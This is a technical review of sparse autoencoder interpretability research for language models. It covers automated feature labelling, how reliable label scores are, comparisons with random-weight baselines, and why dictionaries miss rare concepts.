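Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use neither the passages nor the explainer. They compute each feature's top-scoring tokens from the weights, at both the input and output ends, and check whether the top ten are alike in spelling and meaning and whether the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. At the output end, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B pass, averaged over layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rises from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. Liu and Deng set the thresholds at the median of one chosen layer, so these shares are better for comparing layers than for counting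 meaningful features.

The features that passed the check did have the predicted effect. Liu and Deng switched off 100 of them in each tested layer and measured how much the score of the associated token changed. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, it changed more than when they switched off a comparable feature that had failed the check.

Many features also act on attention, which moves information between tokens. Some affect which earlier tokens a token attends to, and others affect how strongly later tokens attend to it. When Liu and Deng switched off features that their method had flagged for the first role, the median change in attention was at least 43 times as large as with matched features. For the second role, it was at least nine times as large. A feature can have a precise effect on attention without matching a recognisable word in either the attending token or the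 one it attends to. A label based on the passages where the feature activates may therefore describe those passages but omit the feature's effect.

For each feature, DAFI writes one statement about what activates it, one about what strengthening it promotes, and one about how the two connect. Liu and colleagues compared the second statement with TokenChange's labels on 100 features, using a score that rises when a label matches tokens that became more likely and falls when it covers tokens that became less likely. DAFI scored 66.7% and TokenChange 27.8%. A different language model, given the same evidence, matched 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions on the output labels.

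In a separate set of 250 features, the statements about both ends passed for 215. Liu and colleagues used a language model to help sort these features by how their two ends relate.

| Relation between input and output | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials → "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism → "Malibu", "Puglia" |
| No connection found | 7.0% | "Progress" → British forms such as "whilst" |

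An ordinary label would therefore leave something out for about 70% of these features, but the omission is often minor. Someone who saw only the label "tourism" would not be very surprised if the model mentioned Malibu. The omission is larger for a feature that is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel".

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could also strengthen features and look for effects on the output, but its labels scored no better overall. On 27 features they averaged 81.6% across three scores, against 83.8% for Delphi, the standard open-source labelling software from the research group EleutherAI. The agent did correct some individual labels, including the television feature's. But correctly describing a feature's effect on the output did not raise these scores, so the agent rarely used the tool for finding such effects. DAFI's gains came under scores that reward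 such descriptions and penalise over-broad ones. Whether agents write better labels therefore depends a good deal on which errors the scores detect.

Agents are also expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. By contrast, in 2024 EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its basic pipeline and Llama 3.1 at $1,300, less than a tenth of a cent each. DAFI used about 760,000 tokens of language model text per feature, more than 150 times as many as TokenChange. At that rate, a small dictionary of 16,384 features would take more than 12 billion tokens. When DAFI reused repairs that had worked on earlier features, all three statements passed for 92% of new features, up from 58%, and fewer rounds were needed. For now, agents make most sense for the few features that an investigation depends on.

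### Features with no pattern to describe

The pipeline requests a label for every feature, whether or not the feature has a pattern. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a blog post about an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, describes feature 62551. The explainer received the feature's five strongest passages and wrote a label about Redbubble, an online marketplace for printed goods, "or common function words" in instructions about it. The top three passages discuss Redbubble, but the fourth resembles the questions page of a honey seller, the seventh is a note about a software fix, and the eighth is an article about an Indian bandit.

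The post tested labels for 40 features on the sixth to fifteenth strongest passages, and they scored close to chance. A method that replaced the passages with verbal descriptions of the model's activations, written by a separate trained network, did no better. The post attributes the low scores to the test's design, since five passages gave the explainer too little information. That may be right for many of the 40 features. For feature 62551, a reader with all the passages could not find a common pattern either, though a handful of passages is too few to rule one out.

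### Three experts and 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bad labels from bad features across a whole dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models each labelled every feature, and each label received three automatic scores. Three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability then each spent about two hours reviewing the features, using software that showed the labels beside passages from four ranges of activation strength.

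The experts began with pairs of features that have similar directions, looking for concepts split arbitrarily between two features. One feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. This resembles absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one. Each label was accurate by itself, so the experts found the fault only by comparing the two features.

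Next, the experts judged whether the labels of individual features matched the passages. When a label did not match, they decided whether the explainers had missed a spelling pattern or a contextual one, or whether there was no pattern to find. A simple classifier trained on these decisions then sorted the rest of the dictionary.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
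| No coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed spelling pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Concept divided arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By this count, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. Arbitrary divisions and missing patterns made up 84% to 90% of the failures. Kim and colleagues attribute both to the SAE and conclude that retraining it would help more than improving the explainer's prompt.

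These figures depend on very few human decisions. The experts placed 88, 85 and 106 features in a final category by hand, well under 1% of the dictionary, and the classifier placed the rest. To check the results, one of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged the 233 features that at least one expert had placed, and the author then settled on reference answers. The comparison uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five categories, giving rare categories the same weight as common ones. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. A rule based on the automatic scores and feature similarity, with no human judgement, scored 0.36 on the same features.

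The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, because the software steered the experts towards ambiguous features, making the 233 features harder than average. The experts also disagreed with each other, mainly about how strict to be in calling a feature well explained. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, which is conventionally considered moderate to substantial.

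The split between missed spelling and missed context is not usable. One expert's results contain 17 times as many missed spelling patterns as another's, and each expert had found by hand only five to nine examples of the two errors combined. The "no coherent pattern" category is more reliable. All three experts reached a similar number for it, and their results included 67% to 87% of the features in that category in the reference answers, compared with 10% for the automatic rule. However, the experts may have been too strict, since they recognised only 55% to 75% of the features listed as well explained in the reference answers.

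Reading the labels before the passages also misled one expert. The explainers had agreed on the label "missing" for feature 10361. The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label, but then looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features.

The SAE may also not be the cause of every feature without a pattern, because the experts looked for patterns in the passages that activate a feature, not in its effect on the output. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features defined by that effect might need a separate category. If some of the 7,000 or so features without a pattern have a clear role in the output, the labelling method missed it, and retraining the SAE would not help.

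### Fifty features checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit was much smaller but used no classifier. They took the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary at layer 20 and compared Delphi's label for each with one a person had written. A label passed only if it met all five criteria. It had to account for most of the feature's activity, including weak and unusual cases, have clear boundaries, fit into one or two short sentences, and state any clear effect on the output.

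Nineteen labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed a role the feature played in the output, two were factually wrong, and three were too unclear or wordy to use. One wordy label listed weekdays and time ranges in 89 words, when a short phrase about times in formal event announcements would have been enough.

Only nine of the 50 labels, or 18%, misdescribed what activates the feature. The overall failure rate is about twice as high because it also counts labels that missed the feature's output role or were poorly written. Those faults matter to someone who relies on labels, but they are different from getting the activation wrong. Because the sample is small, the true failure rate under these criteria could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, even if the 50 features were chosen at random.

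### Why the rates are not comparable

The two studies counted different things, so the 38% can't be compared directly with the roughly half of features that Kim and colleagues' experts did not find well explained. The two figures therefore don't show that labels for the smaller model are better.

| Study | Features | Counted against a label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 16,384, few judged by hand | No match with the passages, or no pattern to match | 49–55% |
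| Parkhamchuk and Payne | 50, all judged by hand | Breaking any of five criteria | 38% |
| *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* | Features with simple text patterns | F1 below 99.5% | About half |
| *Descriptive Collision* | 722 with human labels | Another feature has the same label | 82.1% |

A feature with a clear input pattern would fail Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit if its label left out its effect on the output, but Kim and colleagues' experts could still call it well explained. Features without a pattern dominate the failures in *DECODE*, and the audit has no category for them. The experts also had three labels to consider for each feature, while the audit used one. The two studies used different models, layers and explainers.

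The highest figure measures duplication among labels, not error. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (May 2026) examines labels that researchers wrote for features in Gemma 2 2B and a much smaller model, Pythia 70M. The 722 features have only 235 different labels, and 101 share the label "plural nouns", which may be correct for all of them. Some duplication is inevitable because the features come from SAEs for different layers and models, each with its own dictionary, and many concern the same few points of grammar.

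The shared wording hides differences between features. The researchers note that some "plural nouns" features are active in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages, while others predict "are" or "were". They wrote notes for 70 of the 722 features, and more than half of these notes contain a qualification, such as "mostly" or "except", that the label omits. People who had studied the features wrote these labels, which average three words, so part of the imprecision comes from the format and would remain even with a perfect explainer.

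Automatic scores do not resolve these differences in definition. Van der Ben and colleagues found the scores unstable, so a gap between two studies' scores can reflect their software as much as their labels.

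## What a good label score does and does not show

A high score means a label predicts where a feature is active. The feature may still not reflect anything the language model learned, since some features are easy to label for reasons that have little to do with the model. Researchers have checked this by scoring SAEs that should do badly because the language model or parts of the SAE have random weights.

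### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they used the ordinary trained version and three random versions that cannot predict text. The first random version kept the trained starting vector for each token and replaced the other weights with random numbers of similar size. The second replaced the starting vectors too. The third was the model as it was before its first training step.

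The researchers also ran a control in which labelling had to fail. They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random starting vector every time it occurred, so no word had a consistent representation.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance was also generally closer between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. The pattern was much the same when the experiment was repeated on two of the smaller models with SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

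The gap in label scores between trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Label scores can therefore distinguish trained models from random ones in some settings, but they did so least well on the largest model in the study, which is small by current standards.

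### Features that follow single tokens

A transformer with random weights still passes on information about its input. A given token always starts as the same vector, and the random weights turn it into another vector that an SAE can learn to recognise. One feature in the untrained Pythia-6.9B was active on the word "papers", whether the passage was about abrasive papers, student essays or vehicle documents. The explainer wrote a label about the word "papers". Such a label is easy to write and can easily score well, even though the model had learned nothing about paper.

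Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature depends on particular tokens. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of a feature's total activity that fall on each different token, the *entropy* is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activity is spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3 (using base-2 logarithms). In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if later features respond to meanings that many words can express. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

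The average label score does not show this difference. In the random models, features whose activity was spread over more tokens tended to have worse labels. The trained model had some features with widely spread activity and high-scoring labels, and these are the best evidence in the study that training gave the SAE more to find. Entropy measures this spread, but it is only a rough guide to abstraction because a feature that responds to unrelated words also has high entropy. The control's features had consistently high entropy and poor labels.

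There is a simple mathematical reason why random weights might preserve structure in text. Suppose a token's vector is already a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of strengths, mostly zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The multiplication changes the directions but not the list z, so an SAE may still be able to recover the same few active items. In small simulations, random networks also made their inputs look sparser, even when the input was noise with no sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these two effects matters more in transformers.

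Text may be especially prone to this problem because a concept often coincides with a rare word. Chess has no equivalent of a rare word that marks a concept like a knight fork, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

The "papers" label is accurate, because the random network preserves the identity of the word and the SAE recovers it. But the high score is not evidence of a learned computation. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare against a random model and develop better measures of how abstract a feature is. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

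### Artificial data with known features

Nobody has a list of the correct features for a real language model, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, to match the data. For each true feature, they found the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle).

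When all the true features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

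Concepts in real text are not equally common, so a second version gave the true features frequencies ranging from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages give rare and common features equal weight. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of true features supply about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% supply about 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the true features and still reconstruct much of the activity, but such an SAE is little help to someone looking for a rare concept. Frequency cannot explain the results of the first version, where three designs reproduced two thirds of the variation with hardly any correct directions.

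The artificial setting is generous in some ways. The activations really are sums of fixed directions, and the researchers know how many directions there are and how many are active at once. In other ways it is harsh or simply different:

- One true feature is active for every five dimensions. In the main SAEs that the researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B, the figure was one active feature for every 14 dimensions.
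- The true features occur independently, whereas in real text the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco tend to appear together.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would be harder. They also tried SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. At a target L0 of 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

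TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, and the researchers conclude that it was an artifact of the simplified data. The simplified data might also explain the other designs' failure. The experiment shows that an SAE can have high explained variance even when most of its directions are wrong, but it does not establish that SAEs recover 7% to 9% of the concepts in a language model.

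### Partly random SAEs on real activations

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores when part of it cannot learn. They trained three handicapped versions alongside ordinary SAEs, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

- *Frozen decoder:* each feature keeps a random direction, and the encoder learns when the feature should be active.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
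- *Frozen encoder:* each feature looks for a random pattern in the activation, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
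| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Probing tests how well the single best feature predicts a property of the text, such as its language or topic, with random guessing scoring 0.50. Editing tests whether changing features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris. Causal benchmarks like this have their own reliability problems.

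The label scores come from one run, in which GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features and ran a detection test on each label. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each of these comparisons uses the baseline that did best on that measure, and no single baseline did well on all three. The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on probing but fell far behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched it on editing, but its margin over guessing on probing was more than a quarter smaller. Across all the models, layers and designs tested, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, though each is based on only three runs.

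The near tie on label scores is partly explained by how detection works. Detection depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a stricter test of label scores. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5. This is a useful warning that some random patterns can be labelled, but the result falls far short of a trained SAE's.

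The soft-frozen directions are not very random either. A similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees, so a direction that starts at a right angle to a concept can end with a similarity of 0.6 to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start in 2,304 dimensions has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given concept, which rules out a close match after training but not a partial one.

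Their stricter versions are more persuasive. With the limit at 0.95, which caps that partial match at about 0.3, explained variance fell to 0.69, but probing still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68. Evidently, much of the performance on these two tests does not require well-learned directions. The researchers point out that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a property by chance. They present the results as a criticism of current tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. They propose that anyone introducing a new design train the same baselines and report the gap on each measure.

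### How far the test set-up moves the score

The comparisons so far held the labelling procedure fixed. Van der Ben and colleagues varied it on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and compared the effect on label scores with the effect of switching between three SAE designs. Of the variation they attributed to either source, SAE design accounted for at most 2% on Pythia and 15% on Apertus on any of the scores. The rest came from the choice of text, the sample of passages, the explainer and the wording of the label.

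Changing the explainer affected scores less than changing the text. Labels from Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini both had an average detection score of about 0.64 on Pythia, though scores for individual features differed more. Lasting differences between features accounted for 75% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia and 85% on Apertus, but only 57% and 44% of the variation in simulation scores. The researchers used the same scorer throughout, so their results do not show how much the choice of scorer matters. Paulo and colleagues had earlier found that a smaller scorer gives lower detection and fuzzing scores.

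When the text changed, differences that persisted across texts explained at most 41% of the variation in detection scores and 16% in simulation scores. Some of this change in scores may be legitimate. One Pythia feature received a label about bacteria and infection from general text and one about computer viruses from program code, and both labels scored well on simulation. But there was also disagreement between two broad collections of web text, and specialised subject matter is a poor explanation for that. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one collection overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as random choices would.

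The draw of passages affected simulation scores the most. Feature 2208 received nearly identical labels from five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Labels therefore need to be rescored even when their wording is similar.

However, this part of the study may overstate ordinary sampling noise. The average simulation score over more than 200 Pythia features also varied between draws, from −0.12 to 0.52. Random differences should largely cancel in an average over that many features, so the draws probably also differed systematically.

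Comparisons between SAE designs were also inconsistent. On Pythia, a standard ReLU SAE scored higher than a Matryoshka SAE on simulation (0.76 versus 0.60) but slightly lower on detection. On Apertus, the Matryoshka SAE scored higher on simulation. Label scores can also fail to distinguish a worse SAE from a better one. When Heap and colleagues cut a Pythia-1B dictionary to a thirty-second of its usual size and allowed 4 active features instead of 32, reconstruction became clearly worse, but label scores remained similar.

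### Label scores and steering

Even a noisy score could be useful if it predicted which SAEs work best in practice. One practical use is *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, to push the text towards a concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's average label score, from a detection-style test, with its average steering score. To score steering, a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

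The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the SAE with the better labels also steers better:

τ = share of pairs that agree − share that disagree

The rank correlation (tau) between label quality and steering performance was 0.30, so the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 520 or more, it was slightly negative and not distinguishable from zero.

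Most features steered poorly, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40, so a feature's effect on the output was a far better guide to steering than choosing an SAE by its labels.

They also report that the link with label scores vanished after this selection, based on a tau of −0.07 between label scores and each SAE's percentage gain from selection. This gain does not measure how well the SAE steered afterwards, and an SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain. The result therefore does not show that clear labels are useless or harmful among effective features. The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, so its results do not show which of two features in one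 dictionary will steer better.

### Comparisons that label scores support

The strongest case for label scores is in comparing two labels for the same feature. If the same scorer tests both labels on the same passages, most of the problems above affect both equally, so it no longer matters whether the feature came from a trained or a random model, or whether its passages happen to be easy. The rewording tests by van der Ben and colleagues support this use, since simulation and detection scores mostly stayed the same when the new wording kept the label's meaning.

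Testing both labels on the same passages also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose one label gives the right answer on 80 of 100 passages and another on 88. If each label were tested on its own random passages, two equally good labels would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. Now suppose both labels are tested on the same passages and their results differ on only 12, with the second label right on 10 of these and the first on 2. Equally good labels would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 26.

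Even with a fixed pipeline, the wrong label can score higher, as the narrow label "so far" did under detection in Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit. The passages need to include near misses and text that activates the feature more weakly, and someone should read the cases where the labels lead to different predictions.

Other comparisons need more support than a single score can give.

| Comparison | What the evidence supports |
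|---|---|
| Two labels for one feature | Reasonable with shared passages, one scorer and near misses |
| Two features in one SAE | Only if the order holds over several draws of passages |
| Two SAE designs | Only a clear gap that holds across draws, texts and types of score |
| Scores from two separate studies | No ranking unless the pipelines match |
| An SAE on a trained model and one on a random model | A lack of difference in the averages does not show that the features are alike |

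When scores are used to compare features or designs, van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with new passages, as the check that takes the least effort. They treat scores as unreliable if consistent differences between features explain less than half of the variation in scores, or if the highest-scoring features in two runs overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Passing this check shows that the scores are repeatable, but it does not show that the model uses the features.

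## Why a concept may have no feature of its own

Even perfect labels would describe only the features that a dictionary contains. If a search of the labels for a concept finds nothing, the language model may lack the concept, the dictionary may lack a feature for it, or the feature may have a bad label. To test whether a dictionary lacks features, researchers pick concepts that a model clearly knows and look for a feature for each one. A dictionary's *coverage* is the share of the model's concepts that have a dedicated feature.

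### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet short phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then labelled each feature, and a person judged whether any label identified the concept as the main thing the feature responds to. A label about mid-20th-century physicists failed, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just passed.

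Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest missed some. Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. Among 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

That figure depends on the labels as well as the features. A borough would count as missing if its feature ranked sixth or was labelled only "places in east London". A borough could also count as found because a feature activated on a single phrase, even if that feature did not activate on other mentions of the borough.

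### The frequency rule

To find out which concepts get features, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other meanings and counted how often each occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. A few words, such as the element "lead", do have other common meanings, so their counts are too high.

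Common concepts almost always had a feature, the rarest had none, and in between the chance of having one rose smoothly with frequency. In all three dictionaries, that chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Alive features | One divided by the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
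| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many alive features, so the rarest concepts it captures are only about 11 times rarer. By the same rule, a dictionary needs about a billion alive features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If 65% of its features were dead, as in the largest dictionary, it would need almost three billion in total. Templeton and colleagues also expect the amount of training text to grow in proportion to the number of features, if each feature needs a fixed number of examples.

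They speculate about a link to Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the *n*th most frequent item occurs about 1/*n* as often as the most frequent one. If a dictionary with N alive features represents the N most common concepts, the rarest of these should have a frequency roughly proportional to 1/N.

The count of alive features is least certain in the largest dictionary. A feature that activates at random on 1 token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never activating in the 10-million-token sample that the researchers used to identify dead features. Some of the 65% of features counted as dead may therefore just be rare.

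It is also unclear whether a concept lacks a feature because it was rare in the SAEs' training data or because it was rare in Sonnet's. The two datasets were very similar, so a concept that was rare in the SAEs' data was usually rare in Sonnet's too. A rarely mentioned chemical element might lack a feature because Sonnet represents it weakly. Weak representation cannot fully explain the boroughs that lack features, since Sonnet could name them all.

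### Why training favours common concepts

The loss gives little reward for representing a rare concept. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, start from a simple case in which each concept is either present or absent and one feature can reconstruct it perfectly. Without a feature, the concept costs 1 whenever it occurs. With one, it costs only the sparsity penalty λ. For a concept with frequency p, a dedicated feature therefore lowers the average loss by

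p × (1 − λ)

When the sparsity coefficient λ is 0.1, a feature for a concept that occurs on 1 token in 1,000 lowers the loss by 0.0009. For a concept that occurs on 1 token in 10 million, the reduction is 10,000 times smaller. A dictionary of N features reaches its lowest loss by representing the N most common concepts, so rarer concepts get no feature of their own, however long training lasts.

Rare concepts also take longer to learn when there is room for them. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, work out the delay. A feature's direction affects the reconstruction only on tokens where the feature is active, so only those tokens contribute to its gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the direction. Averaged over all tokens,

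average gradient = p × gradient when the feature is active

The error in an isolated feature's direction shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηpt), where η is the learning rate, p is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active, and t is training time. A feature active on 1 token in a million therefore needs 10,000 times as long as one active on 1 token in 100 to shrink its error by the same factor.

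Researchers usually train SAEs with the Adam optimiser, which partly compensates by enlarging the updates of parameters with small gradients. In a simplified calculation, Vafaii and colleagues find that the slowest part of the decoder still lags behind the fastest by a factor of at least the square root of the frequency ratio, or 100 in this example.

### A correction for slow learning

In October 2026, the same researchers proposed an update that divides out p, so that rare and common directions improve at the same rate. It uses the *natural gradient*, which measures an update by how much it changes the probabilities a model assigns, not by how far the parameters move. The cancellation is exact only if the feature values stay fixed during the update and the method's prior expectations about which features are active, singly and in pairs, match what it infers from the data.

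Their SAE, BeFOND, also computes feature values differently. It revises its estimates over repeated steps instead of using an encoder. Features with overlapping directions suppress each other, so once one feature has accounted for part of an activation, the features that overlap with it weaken.

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark with correlated features, using 16,384 true features and a dictionary of the same size. The table gives the average F1 for detecting the rarest quarter of the true features.

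| Method | Standard training | Improved training |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Repeated estimation with Adam | 0.73 | not tested |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.82 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | not applicable |

The improved versions, each run once, use better-tuned sparsity and extra steps to keep features from going inactive. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka, one of these steps restarts inactive features in directions that the reconstruction is missing. These changes alone close much of the gap, which suggests that standard training was missing many features that a sparse autoencoder can learn.

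Matching Pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, reached 0.82 without the correction. Much of BeFOND's lead over the standard designs therefore probably comes from its better estimates of which features are active. The correction also seems to matter, because with it BeFOND scored higher on rare features after 1,000 updates (0.28) than either of two variants with ordinary gradients did after 100,000, though the researchers tuned each variant separately.

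This benchmark is also a favourable case, because the dictionary had room for every true feature. If a language model has more concepts than the dictionary has features, faster learning does not create more room, and the average loss still favours common concepts.

The advantage was much smaller on a real model. With 524,288 features for Gemma 2 2B, a classifier using BeFOND's single best feature averaged 78.9% accuracy over 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE trained on the same amount of text. This average is a poor measure of performance on rare concepts, and nobody has a list of Gemma's rare concepts to test against.

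### The recovery principle

If dictionaries fill up from the most common concepts down, a larger dictionary should keep what a smaller one found and add to it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version of this, which they call the *recovery principle*. They start from a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a model has a fixed list of M basic concepts and every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of their directions. The proof also needs these assumptions:

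- The directions are distinct enough that the strengths of the active concepts can be recovered from the activation.
- No concept always occurs together with another, and the strengths of the active concepts vary freely.
- The dictionary allows K active features per activation, the same number as the true list, and its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

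A small dictionary should often learn basic concepts rather than convenient mixtures of them. Peng and colleagues explain why with an example about vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could coin the word "sidewalktree". They would then have to combine it with a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" describe both scenes without the extra vocabulary or the longer descriptions.

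The theorem concerns a dictionary of m features, with m smaller than M. Number the concepts from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the frequency of concept i. The dictionary is certain to have a close match for concept i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M)

The constant C does not depend on the size of the dictionary or the list. The sum is the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the m most common. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer concepts.

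The guarantee is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose the *n*th concept's frequency is proportional to 1/*n*². The sum is then roughly proportional to 1/*m*. Even if *C* were only 1, the theorem would cover about the first √*m* concepts, or 64 concepts for a dictionary of 4,096 features and about 360 for one of 131,072. Under Zipf's law, where frequency falls as 1/*n*, the sum can exceed the frequency of even the most common concept, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. In the researchers' simulations, SAEs recovered far more concepts than the theorem guarantees.

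A related theorem covers hierarchies, in which a specific concept such as "potatoes" never occurs without a general one such as "food". Together the two theorems lead to three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features in a small dictionary have matches in every larger one | About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 did |
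| Dictionaries trained on different texts share features | 26% to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components |
| Large enough dictionaries represent both general and specific concepts | On letter prefixes, places and species, average detection at every level was best at 65,536 or 131,072 features |

For the first prediction, two features counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The exact shares were 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other. Matching features by when they were active instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

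These results are evidence against the view that larger dictionaries simply break every feature into finer ones, but weaker evidence that the persistent features are the model's basic concepts. The theory predicts only that "many" features will persist, so 40% might also have counted as a success. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees between matched features. Two dictionaries could also share a mixture of concepts because the same training objective favoured it in both.

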